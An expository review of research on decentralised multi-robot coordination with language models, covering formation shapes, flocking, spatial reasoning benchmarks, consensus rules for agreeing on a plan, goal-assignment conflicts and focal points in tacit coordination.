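### What the tests leave open

Li and colleagues did not give the same task to a central planner, so we can't tell from their results how much of the failure came from decentralised control. The run with the fixed agent suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo would also have done poorly as a central planner. But a central planner writes all five positions in one answer, which might have made it more obvious that they were the same.

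The error measure also has weaknesses. Five agents in a straight line, each 5 units from the next, get a perfect score of zero on the circle task. A pair and a triangle far apart also score zero if the gaps within each are 5 units. The measure also doesn't distinguish gaps that are too small from gaps that are too large, so a group collapsed to a point gets the same score as a group with gaps of 10 units.

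These weaknesses do not change the conclusion that the GPT-3.5 groups failed, because Li and colleagues also plotted the agents' paths, which showed them gathering. The weaknesses would matter more if a newer model scored well, because a low error would not prove that its agents had formed a circle. A better test would also measure how far each agent is from a common centre and whether the agents are evenly spread around it.

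In the abstract, Li and colleagues conclude that language models can't meaningfully understand keeping a shape or a distance. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only one model, with ten runs per setting. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they say that a model with stronger reasoning might do better.

### Flocking with GPT-4o

*Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in NetLogo, a program for simulating groups of simple agents. The researchers simulated 30 birds for 800 steps and repeated this five times. GPT-4o steered five of the birds, and ordinary boids rules steered the other 25.

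The software only selected the birds within the steered bird's range of vision and listed their positions and headings, along with limits on turning. The model had to work out the new heading itself. It had no memory of earlier steps, so each prompt had to contain all the information required for that step.

The researchers revised the prompt several times before the flock behaved well:

1. The first version named the principles of separation, alignment and cohesion. The model often surrounded its answer with long explanations, so the software could not read it.
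2. The second version asked for JSON only. Small clusters formed briefly. Some of the model's headings were numerically close to those from the boids rules but pointed in opposite directions.
3. The third version specified compass headings, with 0 degrees for north and 90 for east. Larger clusters formed, though some birds still flew off in seemingly random directions.
4. The fourth version added a field for reasoning before the heading, because the researchers had noticed that the model calculated correctly when it explained itself and made errors when it gave only a number. Flocking improved considerably.
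5. The fifth version told the model to turn by the shortest route. The birds then formed larger and more stable groups, comparable to those in the original program.

The third revision is a reason not to blame every wrong direction on poor spatial reasoning. In school trigonometry, angles start from east and increase anticlockwise, so 135 degrees points north-west, whereas on a compass it points south-east. A model that uses the wrong convention can send a bird the opposite way even if its arithmetic is correct.

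The same researchers also tested simulated ants that followed scents, and in that test they let the software do some of the spatial work. The ants followed scents much more reliably when the prompt described the stronger scent as in front or to the left instead of giving the strengths as numbers.

In the published version of *Multi-agent systems powered by large language models*, the birds that GPT-4o steered stayed near the edges of the flock instead of collapsing together, and came within one unit of another bird much less often than the rule-driven birds did. They had 6.3 flocking neighbours on average, compared with 9.2 for the rule-driven birds around them and 11.4 for birds in flocks with no language model. The researchers describe this behaviour as conservative, and suggest that the model may also interpret distances differently from the rules. The GPT-4o birds had fewer collisions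 partly because a bird at the edge has fewer others to hit.

This success is limited because twenty-five birds were following reliable rules, so a flock would have formed whatever the other five did. The experiment included no flock steered entirely by GPT-4o. The task was also easier in that the birds did not have to form a particular shape. The model output only a heading, so it could not set the middle of the group as a destination. The experiment does show that a 2024 model with a carefully revised prompt could steer birds into a flock without crowding it.

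### How well newer models read coordinates

Tests suggest that newer models have largely overcome the left-right problem. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) tested models on grids described only in text, with 100 examples per task. In some tasks, directions were fixed to the grid, while in others "left" and "right" depended on which way an imaginary agent was facing, so the model had to update them after every turn.

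| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Follow directions from the agent's viewpoint, on a flat grid | 71% | 100% |
| Describe a route in fixed directions | 89% | 100% |
| Describe a route from the agent's viewpoint | 67% | 100% |
| Say where an object is relative to the viewer | 96 | 100 |
| Say where an object is relative to another object | 65.5 | 93 |

The first three rows give the percentage of fully correct answers. The last two give a score out of 100 for how well the model's direction words matched the correct ones.

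GPT-4o's errors often came from returning to the fixed grid after it had started to reason from the agent's viewpoint. In one answer, it was facing west and had to turn right, which should have left it facing north, but it concluded that it was facing east, which is to the right on an ordinary graph. Gemini 3 Pro also handled harder versions, with long routes and steps that were not whole numbers. It was less reliable, scoring 0.62 out of 1, when Sidhu and Hockenmaier combined the tasks and it had to follow a route, pick out two structures from a list of blocks and say how they were placed relative to each other.

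Training can also improve a model without making it larger. Sidhu and Hockenmaier trained the small model Llama-8b on 3,000 examples with written reasoning, and its accuracy at following directions on a flat grid rose from 33% to 82%, above GPT-4o's. That matters for robots that have to carry their own computers, although training on grid puzzles doesn't guarantee good decisions in a moving group.

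Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, found a sharper divide when they gave 13 models written descriptions of household scenes. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on simple facts about objects but about 23% on questions that required a change of viewpoint. Asking it to reason step by step raised its viewpoint score by 32 percentage points, but lowered a much smaller model's score by 16. Pan and colleagues did not test models that reason at length by default, so their results don't describe the strongest models of 2026.

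Pan and colleagues also gave the same text to people, who scored zero on the hard viewpoint questions in all eight languages tested. They attribute this to the difficulty of holding a whole scene in memory from text alone. A low score on such questions therefore doesn't indicate a failing specific to language models.

For robot groups, the choice of coordinates matters as much as the choice of model. In the circle test, all the agents used one fixed set of axes, so no model had to interpret positions from another agent's viewpoint. If a robot reports objects as "ahead" or "on the left", every teammate that reads the message has the harder task of working out where they are from that robot's viewpoint. Software can avoid this by converting each report to shared coordinates before a model receives it.

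Agents using newer models can each plan a correct shape and still disagree about which of them should stand where. In Li and Zhou's experiments, five real drones using GPT-5 therefore relied on an added procedure for agreeing on a plan, and they settled into a stable circle.

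## Agreeing on one formation when each robot has its own plan

Even if every robot's model can draw the shape correctly, the group can still fail in two ways. The robots' plans may differ in rotation, as with the two triangles that would have left robots 2.99 units apart. Robots with the same plan may also choose the same slot, or position, within it. The robots therefore need to give the same answer when choosing a plan but different answers when choosing slots.

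### The odds of choosing different slots

Suppose *n* robots each pick one of *n* slots at random, without knowing what the others will pick. There are *n*ⁿ possible combinations, and *n*! of them contain no duplicates, so the chance that every robot gets its own slot is *n*!/*n*ⁿ.

| Robots and slots | Chance that all choose differently | Average number of slots left empty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 0.9 |
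| 4 | 9.4% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 3.5 |

These odds are poor, but robots with nothing to tell them apart can't do better in a single simultaneous choice. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if all agents choose independently with the same probabilities, they are most likely to pick different options when every option is equally likely, so any shared preference lowers the odds. For example, if two robots each pick the left of two slots with probability *p*, they choose different slots with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when *p* is one-half, 18% when *p* is 0.9, and zero when both always go left.

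### Why copies of a model pick the same slot

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two identical robots midway between two charging bays that can each serve only one robot. The paper argues that the robots will make the same decision and never separate, whatever strategy they adopt. This is true if they use no randomness, but if each tossed a coin to choose a bay, they would separate half the time.

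Language models usually answer with some randomness, but they strongly favour certain answers. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that models asked for random numbers still favoured certain ones even at a very high "temperature", the setting that makes a model's answers more varied. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), when models had a reason to answer differently from a partner, two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 8% for random pairs of models. The same models could readily list many valid answers.

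Copies of a model are much better at making the same choice than at making different ones. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had thirteen models play single-round games with copies of themselves. The copies could not communicate, but the researchers told them that the other players ran the same model. A score of 1 was the best possible joint result, −1 was the worst, and 0 was a standard benchmark for players who can't coordinate. Several open models scored above 0 in games that rewarded matching but below −0.5 in two-player games that required different choices.

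The two commercial models did well even when their copies had to make different choices, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. In a simple game of this kind, the benchmark is roughly what two copies would score by choosing at random, which is also the most that indistinguishable copies can achieve. The copies were therefore probably distinguishable, perhaps because the researchers set them up as Player 1 and Player 2.

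Yuan and colleagues tested how much difference such a label makes. Two agents had ten steps to take eight targets. In one version, an agent took a target only if the other agent chose a different one. In another, both had to choose the same target. The prompt told the agents to work out a division of labour from what they could both see, and then to take the part that fitted their own label. With randomness switched off, the open model Qwen3.5-35B completed the following shares of 150 runs:

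| How the prompt distinguished the agents | Had to choose differently | Had to choose the same |
|---|---|---|
| Identical descriptions | 0.7% | 100% |
| Numbered A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 100% |
| Called Leader and Follower | 100% | 100% |

Raising the temperature was a poor substitute for labels. Agents with identical descriptions never succeeded in choosing differently more than 13% of the time. Labels also needed instructions for using them. With randomness off, the agents completed no runs when the prompt contained the words "Leader" and "Follower" but did not tell them to divide the work.

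Asking each model to predict its teammate's choice helped only partly. The predictions were more than 90% accurate when the agents had to choose the same target, but only about 30% accurate when they had to choose different ones. This suggests that the circle test's advice to consider how the other agents might behave may not help much.

Robots in a formation differ usefully in their positions, but their prompts don't always make use of this. In the sample exchange printed with the first version of LLM-Flock, the software asks for a plan before it sends any positions, and it never gives the robot a number. The model still writes "Since my index is 0" and takes the first corner of its triangle. The other two robots would have received the same prompt, so their models could easily have made the same assumption and sent all three robots to one corner.

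### How LLM-Flock settles on a plan

Li and Zhou published LLM-Flock in May 2025 and revised it in October 2026, with newer models and a new layer for avoiding collisions. The system works as follows:

1. Each robot's model writes a plan, which lists one slot for every robot in the team and says which slot this robot will take.
2. Each robot calculates its influence, which is the number of neighbours within radio range divided by the number of robots in the team, *N*.
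3. If a neighbour has higher influence, the robot drops its own plan and adopts that neighbour's.
4. A robot that has adopted a plan takes the nearest free slot in it.
5. The robot's model receives this slot as a destination and chooses the next waypoint, within the speed limit.

The robots repeat the comparison as they move, since their neighbours change. The language models write the plans and choose the waypoints, but a fixed rule determines whose plan the robots follow. A robot's influence therefore doesn't measure the quality of its plan. A robot in the middle of the group has more neighbours than one at the edge, so its plan can reach more of the team in one step.

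### Four robots, worked through

Suppose four robots must form a square with 10-unit sides, centred on (50, 50). Their radio range is 15 units and they can move 6 units per round. Robots A and C plan an upright square, with corners at (45, 45), (55, 45), (55, 55) and (45, 55). Robots B and D plan the same square rotated by 45 degrees, with corners at (50, 57.07), (57.07, 50), (50, 42.93) and (42.93, 50).

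Without an agreement rule, the robots could crowd together at the top. If A takes its upper-left corner, C takes its upper-right corner, and B and D both take the top slot, A and C finish 5.41 units from that slot instead of 10. B and D collide unless something stops them.

With the rule, the robots' starting positions decide whose plan they use.

| Robot | Start | Neighbours in range | Influence | Slot in B's plan | Position after one round |
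|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (36, 54) | B | 0.25 | left | (41.20, 51.00) |
| B | (48, 52) | A, C, D | 0.75 | top | (50, 57.07) |
| C | (60, 58) | B | 0.25 | right | (57.94, 52.37) |
| D | (52, 39) | B | 0.25 | bottom | (50, 42.93) |

B has the most neighbours, so the others adopt its plan. B keeps the top slot, and each of the other robots takes the slot nearest to its own position. B and D arrive in the first round. A and C have about 2 and 2.5 units left, so they complete the square in the second round.

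### Ties and slots taken twice

The example works because B has higher influence than any other robot. As printed, the rule has no tie-break. If all four robots had started within 15 units of one another, each would have had an influence of 0.75, and all four would have kept their own plans. A team of two could never agree under this rule, since each robot is the other's only neighbour and their influence is always equal.

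Ties also become more common as a formation takes shape. Three robots standing 10 units apart are all in range of one another, but in a finished circle of ten robots with the same spacing, each robot has exactly two neighbours in range. Robots that reach such an arrangement without agreeing can no longer reach agreement.

With three robots, the outcome can depend on the order in which they meet. The first two to meet are tied, so neither changes its plan. If the third then comes within range of only one of them, the robot it meets has two neighbours, and the other two adopt that robot's plan. If the third comes within range of both in the same round, all three are tied and keep their own plans.

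Disagreement can also persist without ties. Suppose one robot has four neighbours, another has three, and the only link between them is a robot with two. The linking robot adopts the plan of the robot with four neighbours but can't pass it on, because the robot with three ignores robots with fewer. The shared centre makes the disagreement less likely to last because it brings both groups to the same place, where the two well-connected robots may come within range of each other.

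One fix would be to use random numbers. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a known method in which identical agents each broadcast a string of random bits once. If all the strings differ, any fixed rule for ordering them also orders the agents. With 32 bits each, the chance that any two of ten robots draw the same string is about one in 95 million. Li and Zhou's robots could attach such a number to each plan, pass plans on to their neighbours, and adopt the plan with the highest number they had received. All robots connected by a chain of neighbours would eventually have the same plan, however many neighbours each one has.

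After the robots agree on a plan, they still have to divide its slots among themselves. In the printed algorithm, each robot resets its own list of free slots, and the robots send no messages about which slots they have taken. If C in the example had started at (58, 60) instead of (60, 58), it would still have adopted B's plan, but the top slot would have been closer (8.52 units away) than the right one (10.04 units). C's list would have shown the top slot as free, although B was already heading there.

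In larger teams, two or more robots would often choose the same slot. On a regular shape such as a circle, a robot's nearest slot is the one closest to its own direction from the centre. If robots approach from random directions, choosing the nearest slot is much like choosing at random, and the odds that every robot picks a different slot are again about 22% for three robots and 0.04% for ten. Teams of ten nevertheless formed circles in Li and Zhou's tests, so the working program probably keeps track of taken slots in some way that the printed steps omit. Robots could do this by announcing their choices, numbering themselves and the slots, or holding an auction.

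### Shape error in simulation

In the revised tests, teams of three to ten simulated robots formed triangles, squares and circles. Li and Zhou ran ten trials of each combination from random starting positions. They used five models: GPT-5, Claude 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Max and Llama-3.1-405b. The first version used OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

The researchers measured Procrustes error, a standard way to compare two shapes. They moved the robots' actual arrangement and the ideal one to a common centre, rotated one to fit the other as closely as possible, and averaged the remaining distances between the robots and their slots. An appendix to the first version uses the average of the squared distances instead. Unlike the spacing error that Li and colleagues used, this measure does not give a perfect score to a straight line of robots that should have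 formed a circle.

The agreement rule clearly helped. For comparison, Li and Zhou had each robot follow its own first plan. In the first version's trials with o3-mini, errors were then much higher and varied more from trial to trial, especially in large teams. Three robots ended up in disorganised positions, and eight that should have formed a square were scattered and misaligned. Poor geometry is unlikely to be the main cause, because o3-mini could calculate a triangle correctly.

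With the rule, all five models in the first version reduced the error over time. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, formed the shapes faster and more accurately than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen-Max and Llama. For the revised version, Li and Zhou again report better stability and convergence than earlier language-model methods.

These results show that the robots need some way to agree, but they are weaker evidence for Li and Zhou's rule in particular. Li and Zhou compared it with no agreement, not with a simple alternative such as using the lowest-numbered robot's plan. The mission message already gives the shape, centre and spacing. If it also gave one angle, ordinary software on every robot could calculate the same slots in the same order, and the robots would only have to choose their slots.

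Agreement can also make a mistake worse. In one trial of the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned a distorted circle for ten robots. The plan spread through the team, and all ten formed that shape. The rule lets a well-connected robot with a bad plan overrule neighbours with good ones. A short program could measure the spacing in each plan before a robot shares it, and Li and Zhou suggest local verification as future work.

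In another failed trial, three robots agreed on a good plan, but one of them repeatedly overshot its slot. Its model, Qwen-Max, correctly calculated that the slot was 2.88 units away but moved the robot the full 6 units allowed, treating the speed limit as the speed to use. The model then checked the distances to the other robots and concluded that the move satisfied every constraint. It made the robot overshoot again in later rounds.

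Both of these failures came from older models, and they matter less as models improve at geometry and arithmetic. But better models don't remove the need for a tie-break rule, because two excellent plans are still incompatible if they rotate the formation differently.

### Keeping the robots apart

Robots with a common plan and separate slots can still collide on the way. The revised LLM-Flock deals with this in two layers. First, it prompts the model to consider urgency, so that when two robots are in each other's way, the one farther from its goal has priority. Second, an ordinary program checks the waypoint the model chose. If the waypoint is unsafe, the program prompts the model again, up to three times. If none of the new waypoints is safe, the robot stands still for that round.

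With prompting alone, collisions occurred in 4, 4 and 6 of 10 trials in three test settings. With the program's check added, none occurred in 30 trials. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the true collision rate with the check could still be as high as about 12% per trial. An operator of real drones would need many more trials, or a proof that the check prevents collisions.

Li and Zhou don't provide a formal guarantee of safety, and any guarantee would depend on which positions the program compares. In the round worked through earlier, two agents finished too close together, although each had moved to a point 5 units from where the other had been standing. Both moves would therefore pass a check that requires a distance of at least 3 units from current positions. To catch this, the check would have to use the positions the other robots intend to move to.

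Even a check of the robots' intended positions can miss a collision along the way. Two robots that swap places start and finish a safe distance apart but meet halfway. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) therefore uses a software verifier to compare whole paths. Each robot's own model proposes a path, and the verifier checks that every pair of robots stays a minimum distance apart at every moment. If any pair doesn't, the verifier sends feedback to the models, which plan again. The models don't have to negotiate with one another, but the system depends on a shared verifier that has every robot's path, so part of the decision is centralised.

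Standing still is usually safe, but it can leave a formation unfinished. If two robots choose the same slot, the first to arrive occupies it, and the collision check keeps the second at least 3 units away. The second robot may wait beside the slot indefinitely while another slot stays empty. The collision layer has worked correctly, so the failure appears as shape error rather than as a collision.

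### The shared centre and the drone flights

Giving every robot the location of the formation's centre removes much of the disagreement that the agents in the circle test faced. It also gives scattered robots a common meeting point before they exchange any messages.

Robots can agree on the centre of a formation without being given one. In *Meanshift Shape Formation Control Using Discrete Mass Distribution* (2026), which uses no language models, each robot starts with its own values for the formation's position and orientation. The robots exchange these values with their neighbours by radio and adjust them until they match. The adjustment rule ensures that they agree in a finite time.

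If robots adjust their own positions towards their neighbours' positions, they gather at one point. They can adjust their values for the formation's centre and angle this way, since all the robots should agree on these. They should not average their lists of slots directly, because if one robot's list is another's turned by half a circle, averaging slot by slot puts every slot at the centre.

The sample exchange from the first version also gives a robot more information than its radio range should allow. The stated range is 15 units, but the message lists two "neighbours" that are 27.6 and 45.9 units away. If the trials did the same, the models could have used information about distant robots to choose their moves.

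Li and Zhou also flew real drones, small quadcopters called Crazyflies. For the first version, which used o3-mini, they report four flights: a triangle with three drones, a square with four, and a cross and a circle with five each. These flights show the method can work on real machines, but four are too few to estimate how often it fails.

The conditions were also favourable. Li and Zhou assume that every robot has its exact position, and the motion-capture room came close to providing this. Outdoors, if two drones were each half a unit from their estimated positions, a planned gap of 3 units could be only 2. The drone results also leave out the time waiting for the models. A drone that drifts in the wind during that time will receive a waypoint calculated from a position it has already left.

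## Settling a conflict over a goal without negotiating

Dividing the slots of a formation among robots is a case of goal assignment, which means giving each robot a different goal. In the simplest version, robots and goals occupy squares of a grid, obstacles block some of the other squares, and a robot moves one square per step. The usual measure of success is the makespan, the number of steps until the last robot reaches its goal. A robot may therefore have to give up its nearest goal to save a teammate a much longer trip.

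### A ranking and a fixed rule

Ismayilov and colleagues gave each robot's model a picture of the grid, the positions of everything on it and, in most tests, a table of every robot's distance to every goal. They prompted the model to draft a full assignment of robots to goals, find the longest path in it, try at least one alternative, and then rank the goals. The robots exchanged rankings once. If two robots picked the same goal, the lower-numbered robot had priority.

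The researchers tested this on 100 random grids, each 20 squares wide, with two to six robots.

| Method | Average makespan |
|---|---|
| Best possible assignment | 13.93 |
| GPT-4.1, new ranking every step | 15.12 |
| GPT-4.1, one ranking at the start | 15.50 |
| GPT-4.1, new ranking every step, no distance table | 17.67 |
| Greedy (in order of number, each robot takes the nearest free goal) | 17.93 |
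| Random assignment | 20.54 |
| LLaVA, new ranking every step | 27.98 |

LLaVA, an older open model, did worse than random assignment, partly because its rankings kept changing and the robots switched goals on the way. GPT-4.1 came close to the optimum with the distance table but barely beat the greedy method without it. Much of its success therefore depended on ordinary software that had already measured the paths.

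The lowest-number rule settles every conflict at once, but it ignores what the losing robot has to do next.

### Asking who should take the goal

Sinishaw and colleagues kept the single exchange of rankings but replaced the rule for settling conflicts. Each robot in a conflict prompts its own copy of the model to choose which robot should take the goal. If all the copies choose the same robot, that robot takes it and the others go to their next choices.

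Two robots in conflict over a goal can each ask their copy of the model "Which of us should go?" Copies of a model are better at giving the same answer than different ones, and "Should I go?" would require different answers. Each robot then compares the shared answer with its own number to decide its move, so the two robots move differently.

All the robots in a conflict receive the same payoff, so none of them gains by claiming the goal at the team's expense. Let *a*ᵢ be the distance robot *i* must travel if it takes the contested goal, and *b*ᵢ the distance to its next choice if it yields. The payoff is:

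- −max(*a*ⱼ, largest *b* among the others), if all name robot *j*;
- −max(*K* + largest *a* among the robots that named themselves, largest *b* among the rest), if they disagree and at least one names itself;
- −(largest *b* + *D*), if they disagree and none names itself.

The payoff is the negative of the time at which the last robot in the conflict would arrive, less a penalty of *K* if robots make rival claims or *D* if none claims the goal. *K* is three-quarters of the grid's width, and *D* is half of *K*. On grids 20 squares wide, *K* is 15 steps, although an actual disagreement delays the robots by only one or two steps.

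In the researchers' example, R1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. G is the preferred goal for both. *K* is 6 and *D* is 3.

| | R2 names R1 | R2 names R2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 names R1** | −8: R1 takes G | −10: both claim G |
| **R1 names R2** | −11: nobody takes G | −5: R2 takes G |

If R2 takes G, it arrives after 4 steps and R1 reaches H after 5, so the team finishes in 5. If R1 takes G, the team finishes in 8, because R2 needs that long to reach H. R1 is nearer to G but should give way, because it can reach H three steps sooner than R2 can. The lowest-number rule would give G to R1, and the team would finish three steps later.

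Sinishaw and colleagues score each outcome from −1 to 1, the same scale they used for single-round games. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst Nash equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium being a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This example has three equilibria: both robots name R1, both name R2, or they choose at random, with R1 naming itself 75% of the time and R2 naming R1 62.5% of the time. The random equilibrium has the lowest average payoff, −8.75, so it scores 0. Agreeing on R2 scores 1, but agreeing on R1 scores only 0.20.

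If the robots disagree, they wait one step and ask again with the candidates in reverse order, because with randomness switched off, the same question would probably produce the same disagreement. If the second attempt also fails, the robots wait another step and the software picks one of them at random.

Simulation software can detect when two answers differ. To do the same, real robots would have to send another message or watch one another move. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that where agreement is reliable enough, robots could send nothing after the rankings, even though this would occasionally fail.

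### Agreement and finishing times

The researchers generated 100 new maps with the same settings and ran seven open models five times on each. These 3,500 trials produced 8,511 conflicts, 98% of them over goals and the rest over a square that two or more robots tried to enter. The researchers paired every trial with a run that used the same initial rankings but let the lowest number win.

| Model | Agreement at first attempt | Makespan, lowest number wins | Makespan, models choose | Failed trials, lowest number wins | Failed trials, models choose |
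|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 | 9 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 | 7 | 1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 | 1 | 0 |

The best possible assignment took an average of 13.17 steps, and the greedy method took 16.11. A trial failed if any robot had not arrived within 100 steps. Letting the models choose reduced the number of failures from 37 to 9.

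Robots would sometimes agree by chance. Two robots that name a winner at random agree half the time, and three robots agree one time in nine. Since 82% of the conflicts involved two robots, random naming would have led to agreement in at most about 43% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did only moderately better. The retry settled more than half of Llama's disagreements, but 16.3% of its conflicts still ended in a random draw, compared with 0.3% or less for the Gemma models.

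Every model finished sooner on average than the fixed rule did with the same rankings. The averages leave out failed trials, so they understate the gain. If each failure counted as 100 steps, the fixed rule's average for Gemma 4 E4B would rise from 14.37 to about 15.1. However, some trials finished later when the models chose, and Llama 3.2 3B reached the best possible makespan in 135 trials, compared with 145 under the fixed rule.

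### Why agreement is not a good assignment

Robots can agree on which of them should have a goal even when neither should have chosen it. Robots running Qwen2.5-VL agreed with each other almost as often as those running the Gemma models, but finished more than a step and a half later. Qwen2.5-VL's rankings caused 1,497 conflicts, while those of the two Gemma models caused 653 and 668.

The initial rankings also explain most of the Gemma models' success. With Gemma 4 12B's rankings and the old lowest-number rule, the robots finished 2.05 steps sooner than with the greedy method. Letting the models settle the conflicts saved another 0.28 steps.

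Even when the robots in a conflict all agree on the option with the highest payoff, the result may not be best for the team, because the payoff covers only those robots. A robot that gives way may head for a goal that a third robot needs more.

The lowest-number rule is also a weak baseline, because it ignores distance. A few lines of code could calculate the payoffs from the same table and pick the robot with the best payoff. Every robot would get the same answer. Six robots have only 720 possible assignments, so each robot could check them all. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what copies of a model can agree on than of the best way to assign goals on a known map.

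### What the agreement depends on

The robots in these trials all had the same full map and the same distances. Suppose R2 in the example wrongly believes that H is 4 steps away instead of 8. By its figures, the team would finish in 4 steps if R1 took G and in 5 if R2 did, so R2 names R1. R1 has the correct figures and names R2, so nobody takes G even though both robots reasoned correctly.

The order in which agents see a list of targets can affect whether they agree on one. In some tests by Yuan and colleagues, two agents had to choose the same target. With a plain prompt, they completed 96.7% of runs when both saw the targets in the same order, but none when one agent's list was reversed. With the division-of-labour prompt, they completed 93.3% of runs even with one list reversed, often by sorting the names alphabetically. Robots that list objects in the order their cameras detect them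 would face this problem, but software could sort every list before the model receives it.

Switching off randomness probably helped too. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* found that copies of a model agreed more often at the lowest temperature and less often at the highest.

Because the robots shared a payoff, they also had no conflicting preferences to resolve. Sinishaw and colleagues' earlier study of abstract games included one in which two players want to match but each prefers a different match. Gemma 4 E4B scored −0.88 in that game, close to the worst possible result. Robots that each tried to minimise their own travel would face a similar conflict. Most of the open models in that study also scored below the Nash benchmark in many games with teams of two or three on each side, so the high agreement between pairs of robots may not carry over to conflicts among many robots.

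The shortest-path routine handled the individual moves. Ismayilov and colleagues also allowed two robots to swap squares, which real robots can't do in a narrow corridor.

### Focal points

People can also coordinate without communicating. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described focal points, options that stand out so clearly that people choose them expecting others to do the same. He asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station.

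*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they choose the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

In a goal conflict, the highest payoff can serve as the focal point. If two payoffs are equal, the models must coordinate on something else, such as the robots' numbers or their order in the prompt. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option in a shuffled list. More reasoning did not improve its coordination.

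The option that stands out can also differ between people and models. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

### Teams of different models

Sinishaw and colleagues tested only identical models, but robots from different manufacturers might run different ones. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, models had to match each other's answers to open questions such as "name a city". Copies of one model matched 72% of the time, pairs of different models 52%, and people 31%. Different models can therefore coordinate quite well, but less reliably than copies.

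Language model agents do worst when several conventions are equally good. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob by switching a light on or off. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as the usual sign for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural sign for a dog, so they failed when paired.

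Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy could worsen results. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. The rest of the time, the informed model turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. In the goal conflicts, models given the same information often agreed, probably because the payoffs there usually made one answer better than the others.

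To fix this, Hayler and colleagues gave all the models a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, and the agents then consistently removed the wall. In other games, the instruction made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option when they could have developed a convention as they played. For robots, a rule such as "the lowest number wins" avoids both problems if all manufacturers adopt it in advance.

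Mixed teams did better when the task gave them a common reference. Yuan and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-35B with Gemma-4-26B, and with a plain prompt the pair completed 98.7% of the runs that required both models to choose the same target. Pairing Qwen3.5-35B with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B reduced this to 78.0%, so the partner's ability mattered as well as its similarity. With the division-of-labour prompt, both pairs completed every run.

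Some evidence also suggests that agents can prepare for unfamiliar partners. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had models write their strategies as programs and refine them by playing against themselves. These agents achieved the best results so far on two coordination benchmarks, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. Hayler and colleagues had found that agents writing strategies as code coordinated poorly, so testing and revising the code may explain the better results.

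Mixing models can still be worthwhile if the models contribute different skills. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of agents in a simulated survival world where they could send messages. Mixed teams made more progress on ordinary tasks than teams whose agents all used the same model, but scored lower on tasks that required coordination.

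A very short message can be enough to get agents to cooperate. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested four different 2024 models in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays most but is risky if others don't join in. The models never cooperated without messages, but did so 96.7% of the time when each could send one word first. Groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and always did so with them. Robots that have already exchanged rankings could likewise broadcast the number of the robot they intend to name, and settle most disagreements before anyone moves.

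## Coordination with a limited view and short messages

In those goal conflicts, every robot received the whole map and every robot's ranking. An agent that sees only nearby cells and receives messages only from nearby agents has neither. It may not know where the goal is, how many teammates it has, or whether some of them have already found what it is looking for.

SwarmBench, a grid world by Ruan and colleagues, tests language models under these conditions. Each agent has a five-by-five view, and its messages reach agents at most two cells away in each direction, one round later. If the agents stand still, information therefore travels at most two cells per round along a row. It takes at least five rounds to reach an agent ten cells away, and four agents in between must relay it.

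Because the messages are anonymous, an agent that receives "ready to push" twice can't tell whether two teammates are ready or one has repeated itself. However, every prompt gives the agent's coordinates on the whole map, so agents can name places in a way that all the others understand. The prompt also includes an indication of the group's progress, such as its score.

### Five tasks on a grid

| Task | What the agents must do | How they score |
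|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Surround a prey that can move two cells per round | One point each time agents or walls fill all four cells next to the prey, which then reappears elsewhere |
| Synchronisation | Switch their own lights on or off until all match | One point each time all the lights match in the opposite state from the last one that scored |
| Foraging | Find food and carry it to a nest | One point per delivery |
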